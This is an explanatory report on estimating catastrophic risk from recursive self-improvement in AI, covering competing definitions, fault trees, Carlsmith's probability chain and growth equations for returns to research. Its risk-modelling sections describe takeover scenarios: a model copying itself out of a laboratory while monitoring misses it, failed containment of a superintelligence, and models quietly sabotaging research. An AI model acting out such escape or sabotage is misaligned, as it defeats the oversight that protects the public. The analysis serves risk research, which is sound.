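# Quantifying catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement in AI: the measurements needed and who should produce them

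## What is to be estimated

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

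An estimate of catastrophic risk has to deal with both the explosion and the proviso about control. The explosion is less certain than Good made it sound. His premises establish that the machine can design a better successor, but not how long each step takes, so progress could speed up or slow down. Suppose that doubling the quality of AI software also doubles the amount of research that AI systems can do. If the next doubling needs three times as much research as the last, it takes 50% longer, and progress slows down even though no human is holding it up. If the next doubling needs only one and a half times as much research, it takes 25% less time, and progress speeds up.

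The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise in 2010 as the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Tom Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Experience in other fields gives reason to doubt it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed far more research labour over time to keep up the same rate of progress. They add that other constraints could also slow progress in AI, since experiments use up computing power, some research tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more, whoever designed it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham,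 Althoff and colleagues (2026) reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because in their models full automation of AI research need not produce one if ideas get harder to find or if some scarce input limits further improvement.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which he applied in 2007 to a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself. Laboratories now instead use a finished model to write code, run experiments and generate training data for another model, and people still decide much of what it works on. Some people call this recursive self-improvement too, and others do not.

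In a July 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found that people use "recursive self-improvement" in three senses. Some, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use it for any feedback in which models' abilities help to improve models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously.

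People can thus agree on every fact about what happens inside a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. In the first sense it began long ago, since programmers have used AI tools to work on AI for years. Favaro and Clark adopt another sense in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and write that "we are not there yet". Lambert also says no, but for a different reason. His newsletter essay *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026) sets three conditions: the loop must be closed, each round must yield a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop must keep running without losing efficiency. He grants that models already perform self-improvement and are becoming central to AI development, but he expects friction to break the conditions and progress to look, in hindsight, more like a straight line than an exponential.

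Lambert and Anthropic would disagree about which future event should change their answer. If a laboratory removed the last human researcher and progress then slowed, only Anthropic's definition would apply. If progress took off while people still chose the research directions, only Lambert's might. Clark has described both a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, and a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the laboratories' productivity, in another June 2026 piece that Cunningham quotes.

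Newer and more technical terms have the same problem. Two 2025 publications, both with the researcher Tom Davidson as an author, use the abbreviation ASARA for AI systems that automate AI research. In one it means systems that can substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company, and in the other it means AI that can replace every human researcher with thirty equally capable systems, each thinking thirty times as fast. A forecaster could reasonably expect these to arrive years apart. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's September 2026 account of its own research used the abbreviation RSI without spelling it out.

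Some of the disagreement is about facts rather than definitions. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers from the laboratories, government, academia and civil society. Some observers see the use of AI in AI research as the early stage of Good's loop. Others compare it to the move from paper to spreadsheets. The two groups expect different things to happen next. Better definitions would not settle their disagreement, but would show that it is over how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. The broad sense of recursive self-improvement has the advantage of leaving that strength to be measured.

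### Acceleration, explosion and the routes to them

Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration for a loop in which AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up even if human labour, training compute (the computing power used to train models) and other outside inputs stop growing. Laboratories hire more people and buy more chips every year, so faster growth in measured AI capabilities could simply reflect the extra spending. Finding out whether an acceleration sustains itself requires estimating how capabilities would grow if the hiring and buying levelled off.

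The paper distinguishes this from what it calls automatability, the point at which AI can make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. A laboratory could reach that point and still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. Progress could also slow down even if the laboratory automated everything.

By September 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at the companies that build them. In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback from AI progress to further AI progress was still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, judged that the gains from newer systems were likely approaching that threshold.

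"Intelligence explosion" has two meanings in these same two papers. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. That sounds like hyperbole, but it describes a definite kind of equation. Let the first doubling of capability take four months, and let every later doubling take three quarters as long as the one before it. The total time is then

4 + 3 + 2.25 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.75) = 16 months,

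and the equation packs infinitely many doublings into those sixteen months. Chan and colleagues mean something that an observer could witness: an AI-driven acceleration that compresses advances which would otherwise take years into months or less. They note that progress must eventually run into computational and physical limits, so the infinite case cannot literally occur.

The two definitions give different answers for the same invented numbers. After eight doublings, a little over fourteen months in, progress runs at ten times its original pace, so a year's worth of the old progress takes about five weeks. Suppose the process then stalls for lack of chips. Chan and colleagues could say that an intelligence explosion had taken place. By the stricter definition it had not, and if "infinity" is taken literally, the probability that one ever will is zero. (Economists call a case in between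 a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every moment.) The looser definition is the useful one for a risk estimate, since the harm depends on how much happens before people can respond. But it requires a way to measure "years of progress", and Chan and colleagues concede that they leave a precise definition of the term to future work.

They regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion from software alone. It is not sufficient, because acceleration can stop early. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in which AI speeds up some parts of model training but not others. Low-level code that runs at 50 per cent of its possible efficiency can at most become twice as efficient. The parts that AI could not improve then limit the speed of training as a whole.

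How much time people would have also depends on the route. The software route covers improvements to algorithms, data, code and the way a laboratory runs its research. A better algorithm may let a laboratory run more copies of a model on the chips it already owns, or train a more capable model with the same computing power. Either way, the laboratory gains automated research labour that it can use almost immediately. On the hardware route, AI helps to produce more and better chips. AI already assists in chip design, and robots might one day automate chip production, but each round still takes years of manufacturing and construction. There is also a financial loop, in which better models bring in revenue or investment that pays for more computing power and data. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop already operates within single firms, though they expect the larger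 economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because it gives the shortest warning, and might give hardly any outside the company. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which an enormous acceleration happens in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate in the outside world. New chip factories and power stations are much harder to overlook. Once a software acceleration has exhausted what existing chips can do, however, it will have to wait for new ones.

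### From a risk narrative to a quantified claim

An estimate of risk has to include the harms that could follow from an acceleration, because the acceleration is not itself a harm. Chan and colleagues expect that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. They also expect it to leave society less time to adapt to dangerous capabilities, and to weaken both human oversight of AI research and the checks that states, companies and branches of government exert on one another.

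Risk combines the probability of a harmful event with its severity, over a stated period. The probability is meaningless without the period, because a 1 per cent chance each year, if it stays constant, comes to almost 10 per cent over a decade. Severity must also be stated, because very different dangers can have the same expected loss. A one-in-ten chance of a thousand deaths and a one-in-ten-million chance of a billion deaths both give an expected loss of a hundred lives, yet few governments would prepare for them in the same way. Estimating the risk from recursive self-improvement also requires a baseline. Advanced AI would carry some risk even if it arrived at the present pace, so the estimate should include only the risk that recursive self-improvement adds.

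Most public statements about the risk from recursive self-improvement don't estimate its probability. Anthropic writes that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems", and Scientific American reported the warning in nearly the same words. Chan and colleagues write that a loss of control "could potentially lead to" catastrophic outcomes, with human extinction at the extreme. These risk narratives are useful because they describe a path from cause to harm, which is needed before anyone can estimate its probability. But "could" applies equally to an event with a probability of one in a million and one with a probability of one in two. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants broadly agreed that scenarios like an intelligence explosion are possible and warrant preparation now, but they differed widely on how likely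 they are. A statement that all of them could sign would have hidden the disagreement that matters most to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

A quantified claim specifies an event, a date, a probability, a range around that probability, and the evidence that would change it. I. J. Good made a forecast with some of these elements in 1965. Vinge (1993) quotes him in *Technological Singularity* as thinking it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one did. A single miss does not refute a probability only somewhat above one half, but it does count against the forecaster, whereas a claim that something "could" happen does not count against anyone if it fails to happen by a given date.

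In May 2026, Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. The version in his own newsletter, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, is about a system that "could autonomously build its own successor". If a laboratory had such a system in 2028 but kept people in charge of the work for safety, the newsletter's forecast would come true but the Axios forecast would not. Neither forecast is about harm, so the 60 per cent figure is not a direct estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

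A range shows how firmly a forecaster holds a number. In August 2025 METR published forecasts of the probability that growth in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power, would accelerate threefold by 2029. The median expert gave 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding forecasting record, gave 8 per cent. The gap between the groups is informative, but it does not replace asking each person how far their own figure might move.

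The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A complete claim using this index might run as follows, with invented figures. There is a 10 per cent probability, with a plausible range from 3 to 30 per cent, that before the end of 2029 the best score on the index will rise within three months by as much as it rose in the whole of 2025. That probability halves if, over the next year, laboratories double the amount of research that AI does for them and their algorithms improve no faster than before. This claim covers only acceleration; a claim about risk would also specify the harm and its size. A critic could dispute every part of the claim, and in 2030 anyone could check whether the event had happened.

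The hardest part of an estimate to supply is the evidence that would change it. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau both hold assumptions that let them explain away contrary observations. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those expecting a plateau saw a sign of limited general intelligence, while those expecting rapid progress blamed poor software tools that would soon be fixed. When AI took over a growing share of research tasks, those expecting rapid progress saw self-improvement accelerating. The other side replied that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check, so quick progress on them only meant reaching the next obstacle sooner. The workshop's organisers concluded that new data may not settle the matter in advance. Forecasters on either side can at least write down beforehand which observation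 would change their estimate, and by how much.

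## Turning a scenario into a risk model

A risk model splits an estimate of catastrophic risk into steps from cause to harm, with a probability for each step and a size for the harm. If AI systems take over more research tasks than expected, a forecaster can raise the probability of the automation step and then check whether any other step has to change. A forecaster with only one overall probability can't easily tell how far the same observation should move it.

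### From an end event to a number

The modeller begins by defining the end event as precisely as any quantified claim requires. Nuclear engineers, who developed much of the method, use events such as damage to a reactor's core. For AI, the event might be that before the end of 2035 a laboratory loses the ability to shut down a system it built.

A fault tree starts from the end event and works back through its causes. Suppose the end event is that an AI model copies itself out of a laboratory. The model has to attempt it and the laboratory's controls have to fail, so an AND gate connects these two causes. The controls fail if the monitoring software misses the attempt or the staff ignore the alarm, so an OR gate connects these two failures. An event tree runs forward. In this example, it starts from the attempt and branches on whether the software raises an alarm, whether the staff react,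 and whether the shutdown works. A fault tree is the natural choice for finding all the ways one disaster could happen, and an event tree for finding how much harm could follow from one kind of accident.

Each branch then gets a conditional probability, which is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. If the software misses one attempt in ten, and the staff ignore one alarm in five, the controls fail with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. For a chain of steps that must all happen, the rule is

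P(end event) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying three quantities: how often something sets off the sequence, how likely the sequence is to run to its end, and how much harm results.

The figure of one ignored alarm in five is only an estimate, so the modeller replaces it, and every other number in the model, with a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times to produce a spread of answers.

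Which link matters most depends on what the model is for. Someone deciding what to measure should look for the link whose uncertainty adds most to the spread of the final estimate. For prevention, the size of a link's uncertainty matters less. The model multiplies the links' probabilities together, so halving any one of them halves the result, and the best target is the one that is easiest to halve, even if everyone already agrees on its value.

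### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2017) drew a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by self-improving AI. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. This leads to a series of increasingly intelligent successors. The resulting superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough of a lead to dominate the world) and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

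The tree has two main branches, and the catastrophe happens only if both occur. In the first, a superintelligence gains the decisive advantage, which requires that superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, that someone creates a seed AI, and that containment fails. In the second, the superintelligence acts unsafely, which requires that humans fail to give it safe goals, that it does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and that nothing deters it. Preventing any one of these six conditions would therefore prevent the catastrophe.

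Further down the tree, a seed AI could come from a new design or from an emulation of a whole human brain. One of the new designs is a specialist that is better than people at AI research but worse at most other things. A takeoff could be hard (too fast for people to intervene) or soft, and either kind could come from more hardware, better hardware or better software. Barrett and Baum also attach interventions to the tree, such as boards that review risky research projects, to show which causes each intervention would affect.

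The model's result depends as much on its logic gates as on the probabilities entered into it. In a 2016 manuscript of the paper, Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but their next sentence describes a case in which both have failed. Requiring both failures fits their definitions better, because a superintelligence that stays contained has no decisive advantage. If each safeguard independently had a 0.5 probability of failing, the probability of containment failure would be 0.75 with an OR gate and 0.25 with an AND gate.

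One gate in the fault tree is marked "AND/OR?" because nobody knew whether a seed AI would need just one of four kinds of safety measure or all of them. Developers could build these measures in before launch: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during takeoff, and anything else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each measure fails half the time, independently of the others. If any one measure is enough, the set fails about 6 per cent of the time. If the AI needs all four, it fails about 94 per cent of the time. A modeller who chose the wrong gate would gain little from better estimates for the individual measures.

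Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on the tree. They considered many of the parameters highly uncertain and thought that rigorous estimates would take a lot of research, which they left as an important task for later. That was reasonable in 2016, and the tree is useful without numbers as a checklist of what would have to go wrong. But nobody can use it to estimate whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million. It would also be awkward to quantify now, because it has no dates and because it assumes that a takeoff happens unless limits stop it, whereas the feedback might be too weak to produce one.

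### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that a capable AI may have reason not to improve itself, because a more capable successor might have different goals and be too powerful to stop. People face the same problem when they create a capable AI. Salib's argument challenges an assumption often made in arguments about self-improvement, that a capable AI would choose to improve itself because greater capability helps with almost any goal.

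In a shorter version on the Alignment Forum, Salib argues that a successor with new goals would want to keep them, so it would not undo a change that went wrong. He doubts that the original AI could foresee the drift and stop in time unless it could already monitor its own inner workings rigorously.

On a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, he said that the danger should be "somewhat lower" than in the standard story if AI systems understand the risk of self-improvement before they can improve themselves. If the ability to self-improve comes first, an AI could use it without seeing any reason not to.

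There are three good objections. The first is the standard view that AIs which can improve themselves probably will. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends this view. The second is that some improvements, such as running the same program on faster chips, carry little danger of changing an AI's goals. The third, which matters most for a risk model, is that the AI may not make the decision. A laboratory can use one model to help build another even if the first model would not choose to build a successor.

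Barrett and Baum's tree has no box for whether the AI is willing to improve itself, and Salib's argument is a reason to add one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI is willing with probability 0.6. If an unwilling AI means no takeoff, every estimate further up the tree shrinks to 60 per cent of what it was. But if developers could get an unwilling AI to do the work anyway with probability 0.8, the new link is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, and the estimates hardly change. So the argument substantially lowers the risk estimate for the older scenario of a seed AI rewriting itself in private, but only slightly lowers it for a laboratory that trains each new model itself. The laboratory estimate would fall further if models began to refuse such work, or to sabotage it without anyone noticing.

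### Chains with numbers in them

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put numbers on a chain of this kind. The chain ends in an existential catastrophe by 2070, caused by AI systems that seek power in ways their makers did not intend. He gave each premise a probability conditional on the earlier ones.

| Carlsmith's premise | Probability |
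| --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the power they could gain | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
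| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. A reader who disagrees with one of his numbers can replace it and recalculate. For example, raising the third premise from 40 to 80 per cent doubles the total. The chain's length is a weakness, however, because small reductions compound. Six steps at 90 per cent each multiply to 53 per cent, so someone who lowers every step a little out of modesty ends up with a low total that they may not believe.

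The six premises in Carlsmith's chain don't include self-improvement. A rapid acceleration would make the first premise more likely to come true by the deadline and leave less time to correct mistakes, which would affect the later premises too. Anyone using the chain would have to change several probabilities at once to represent the acceleration.

Engineers call the general approach probabilistic risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why it can't be applied directly to AI. An engineer can assess a power grid by drawing its generators, lines and transformers and combining their known failure rates. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system can also discover ways to fail that its designers didn't include in the diagram. The paper compares the task to modelling a control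 system whose logic might rewrite itself while it runs.

In one approach, assessors estimate likelihood and severity in wide bands, each spanning orders of magnitude, and record the assumptions behind every choice. To avoid examining only the dangers that people already talk about, they work systematically through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths from the system to the harm and from the harm back to the system. Wide bands suit events that have never happened, but two assessors can agree on a band even when their estimates differ by a factor of five.

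The non-profit SaferAI has gone further with numbers, for a different danger. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyber attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They worked in six steps:

1. They chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
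2. They split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker each year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage in dollars. They split the chance of success further, using a public catalogue of hackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK.
3. They estimated a baseline for attackers who get no real help from AI.
4. They picked two benchmarks of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of what an AI system can do.
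5. They asked experts how each part of the model would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given benchmark task.
6. They combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

With the best AI available in October 2025, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, but Murray and colleagues suspect that part of this fall is an artefact of how they estimated the effect of AI. Human experts made the estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the rest, the team used a language model playing five different experts, and it often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off a long upper tail in this way lowers the average even if the attack hasn't changed.

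In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts expected much larger increases in damage than the language model did, sometimes more than ten times larger. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions. The risk models seem more useful for comparisons, which showed that none of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario. A company that watched only the success rate of attacks would therefore miss much of the change.

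Barrett and Baum model self-improvement but give no numbers, Carlsmith's numerical estimates don't cover it, and SaferAI's nine models are about people misusing AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a similar split across the field, where some researchers build scenarios and others estimate quantities, often separately. SaferAI intends its method to cover loss of control too, but did its extensive testing on cyber attacks.

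Extending SaferAI's approach to self-improvement would be difficult. Loss of control has no shared catalogue of steps comparable to MITRE ATT&CK, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts. The baseline is also harder to define. SaferAI could draw on records of attacks from before AI was much help to hackers, but the baseline for self-improvement is a future in which AI keeps advancing at roughly its present pace, for which there are no records.

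The remaining difficulty is representing the feedback loop, in which better AI leads to better research, which leads to better AI. SaferAI drew its models as Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. A standard network can't contain a circle of arrows, so it can't represent the loop directly. A modeller can instead copy the diagram for each period, so that AI in 2027 affects research in 2027, which affects AI in 2028. But Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling change over time adds many more parameters to estimate, and more uncertainty with them.

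### A worked example with four links

A shorter chain avoids the circle by treating the whole loop as a single event that either happens or doesn't. The ranges below are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic. The outcome being estimated is that AI largely automates AI research by the end of 2032, a large acceleration follows, and safeguards fail during that acceleration. The chain doesn't include how many people would be harmed, so a full risk model would also need an estimate of severity.

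| Link, given the links above it | Low | High | High ÷ low | Share of the spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI largely automates AI research by the end of 2032 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 13% |
| The feedback is strong enough to sustain an acceleration | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 28% |
| The acceleration becomes large before it stalls | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 22% |
| Safeguards fail | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 36% |

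Multiplying the low values gives 0.003, and multiplying the high values gives about 0.25, which is 84 times as much. The last column shows each link's share of that factor of 84. The shares are calculated with logarithms because the links' ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The last link's high value is 5 times its low value, so its share is log 5 ÷ log 84, or 36 per cent. SaferAI also used logarithms to divide an increase in risk among its causes.

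The last link contributes most to the uncertainty because its high value is five times its low one. If further research narrowed it to between 0.2 and 0.3, the product would run from 0.006 to 0.15, a factor of 25. Settling the automation link at exactly 0.7 would still leave a factor of 47. With these ranges, someone who wanted a tighter estimate should study safeguards before automation, although automation is probably easier to measure. Other ranges could reverse that advice.

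The product reaches the extremes of 0.003 and 0.25 only if all four links are at the same end of their ranges. If we instead draw the four values separately, with every value within a range equally likely, the average product is about 0.05, and nine draws in ten fall between roughly 0.014 and 0.12. Much of this narrowing comes from assuming that the four uncertainties are unrelated.

The four values are probably correlated. If AI turns out to be better at research than expected, automation comes sooner, the feedback is stronger, the acceleration may go further, and safeguards have less time to adapt. In the extreme case, where all four values rise and fall in lockstep, the average product increases from 0.05 to almost 0.08, and the middle 90% of draws range from 0.005 to 0.22. Treating the links as independent would therefore understate both the risk and the uncertainty.

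According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume that the steps of an attack are independent. They say this assumption is rarely justified, partly because an AI system that is good at one step is probably good at the others. Modelling the dependence properly takes a lot of work, since four steps have six pairs to consider and ten have forty-five. SaferAI partly addressed the problem by taking all the values in each run from the same expert, so that a pessimist's estimates stayed together.

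A separate mistake is to use the wrong probability for a link in the first place. The last link needs the chance that safeguards fail *during a large acceleration*. Suppose experts put the chance of failure at 0.12 across all possible futures, most of them slow, but at 0.3 in a fast one. Anyone who put 0.12 into the chain would get a result two and a half times too low. The connection could also run the other way, if automated researchers improved safeguards faster than they improved everything else. (Whether anyone's estimates of such things deserve trust is a question about expert elicitation, and no arrangement of the links can answer it.)

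Even a chain with exact probabilities covers only one route to harm. An acceleration that stalled early could still produce an AI system with dangerous hacking abilities. A government might attack a rival's data centres because it expected an acceleration that never came. Suppose the four-link chain has a 5 per cent chance of running to its end and always causes a catastrophe when it does, and that other routes cause one in 4 per cent of the remaining futures. The total probability of catastrophe is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04, or about 0.09, nearly double the figure from the chain alone.

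For this reason, workshop participants thought that many present methods may give only lower bounds. A lower bound can help to compare the known routes, and a high one is a reason to act, but a low one can't show that an AI system is safe, because the missing routes might account for most of the risk. Barrett and Baum put boxes marked "other" on many branches of their tree to allow for causes they hadn't thought of. Anyone who quantifies the tree will have to assign those boxes a probability too, because leaving them blank treats it as zero.

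## The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if better AI adds to research effort faster than further improvements get harder to find. Economists compare these two forces with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in a whole economy. Applied to AI, the equation relates A, the quality of AI software, to E, the effective research labour used to improve it. Researchers usually measure A by algorithmic efficiency, so A doubles when a laboratory needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability.

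### Deriving r

The equation for the pace of improvement is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) captures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

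(dA/dt) / A = E^λ / A^β

If the research staff stays the same size and β is positive, this growth rate falls as A rises. To keep the rate constant, a laboratory has to multiply its research labour by 2^(β/λ) each time A doubles.

Before automation, the laboratory gets that labour by hiring. After full automation, better software supplies it. Chan and colleagues assume that research labour then grows in proportion to software quality, so that E = kA for some constant k. If A measures how efficiently models run, the assumption follows directly, because halving the computing power that a model needs lets the same chips run twice as many copies. If A measures how efficiently models train, the assumption is shakier. Better training yields a more capable model rather than more copies, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one replaces. Substituting kA for E gives

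(dA/dt) / A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. The growth rate now rises with A if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort, and the threshold is r = 1. The table shows what happens on either side of it when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes four months.

| r | β | Length of the first four doublings, in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 4, 4.8, 5.7, 6.7 |
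| 1 | 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 4, 3.5, 3.0, 2.6 |

At exactly 1, progress is exponential.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply. A λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.25 give an r of 2, and each doubling takes 84 per cent as long as the one before. A λ of 1.5 and a β of 1 give a lower r of 1.5, yet each doubling takes only 71 per cent as long. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) instead uses r for 1 + λ − β, which also passes 1 when λ passes β but usually has a different value (1.25 instead of 2 in the first example).

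Ord also points out that if A only measures efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of copies of equally clever researchers rather than an explosion of *intelligence*. He treats this as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves cleverer whenever that was more productive.

### What the estimates of r rest on

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for Epoch AI by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, estimates r for three subfields of AI research. Roughly, r is the number of times that software quality doubled for each doubling of research input. Ho and Whitfill measured input by counting papers in OpenAlex, a public database of research, because a paper count reflects both how many researchers there are and how productive they are. For output, they used existing estimates of how fast software had improved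 in each field. These estimates give only average growth rates, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume steady progress. They then fitted Jones's equation by Bayesian inference, using starting assumptions weak enough that the results depended mostly on the data.

Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9 and give three 90 per cent intervals, but they don't say which field each interval belongs to. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) matches two of the intervals to their fields. That leaves the third and widest for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error.

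| Subfield | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.069 to 3.212 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.727 to 2.094 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.380 to 2.708 |

Two of the three intervals include values below 1, and the interval for language models only just excludes them. The central estimates suggest that progress would accelerate after full automation, but the data are also compatible with progress that gradually slows.

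The average λ across the three fields is 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic, and it is another sign of how little the data can support. They hope the ratio of the two exponents is more reliable than either exponent, because the data constrain them better jointly than individually.

They also tried a method that doesn't count papers. Between 2022 and 2025, by their figures, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold, while language models needed about a third as much training compute each year for the same performance. They put computing power at about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending and weighted the two inputs accordingly. In natural logarithms, which turn growth factors into rates, the calculation is

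r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

So the same researchers, looking at the same technology, get nearly 1.9 from paper counts and slightly less than 1 from one company's accounts. (If experiments need computing power and its supply stands still, they calculate that every estimate shrinks by about a factor of three, to below 1.)

Some known errors push the estimates up. Computing power and software improved together over the years in the data, and some software improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives much larger gains when training compute is plentiful than when it is scarce. Attributing all of this progress to software overstates what researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. If half of the measured software progress in language models had depended on growing computing power, the estimate of 1.89 would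 fall to about 0.95.

Other errors push the estimates down. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as further training and better software tools around the model. They also treat a cleverer researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. If no number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius, gains in capability would add more to research than the equation allows. Estimates based on the company accounts are also biased downward, because OpenAI's researchers draw on academic work. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and computing power have grown more slowly than the laboratories', so including them would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r.

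The direction of some errors is unknown. Counting only papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which help to train deep networks and came from computer vision. But counting every vision paper would include much irrelevant work. Economists have also tested Jones's equation mostly on growth of a few per cent a year, whereas an automated laboratory might multiply its research labour many times over within a few years.

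### The condition when people still do part of the work

However accurately r is estimated, it applies only to a laboratory where AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also covers a laboratory where people still do some of it. They measure the strength of each step in the loop as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed.

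Algorithmic improvements depend on research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute. They also depend directly on how much progress researchers have already made, since earlier discoveries can make the next one harder or easier. Better algorithms then raise AI capability, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

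In symbols, with R for research effort, C for capability, Ȧ for dA/dt and ε for an elasticity, this is

[ε(Ȧ,R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))] × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

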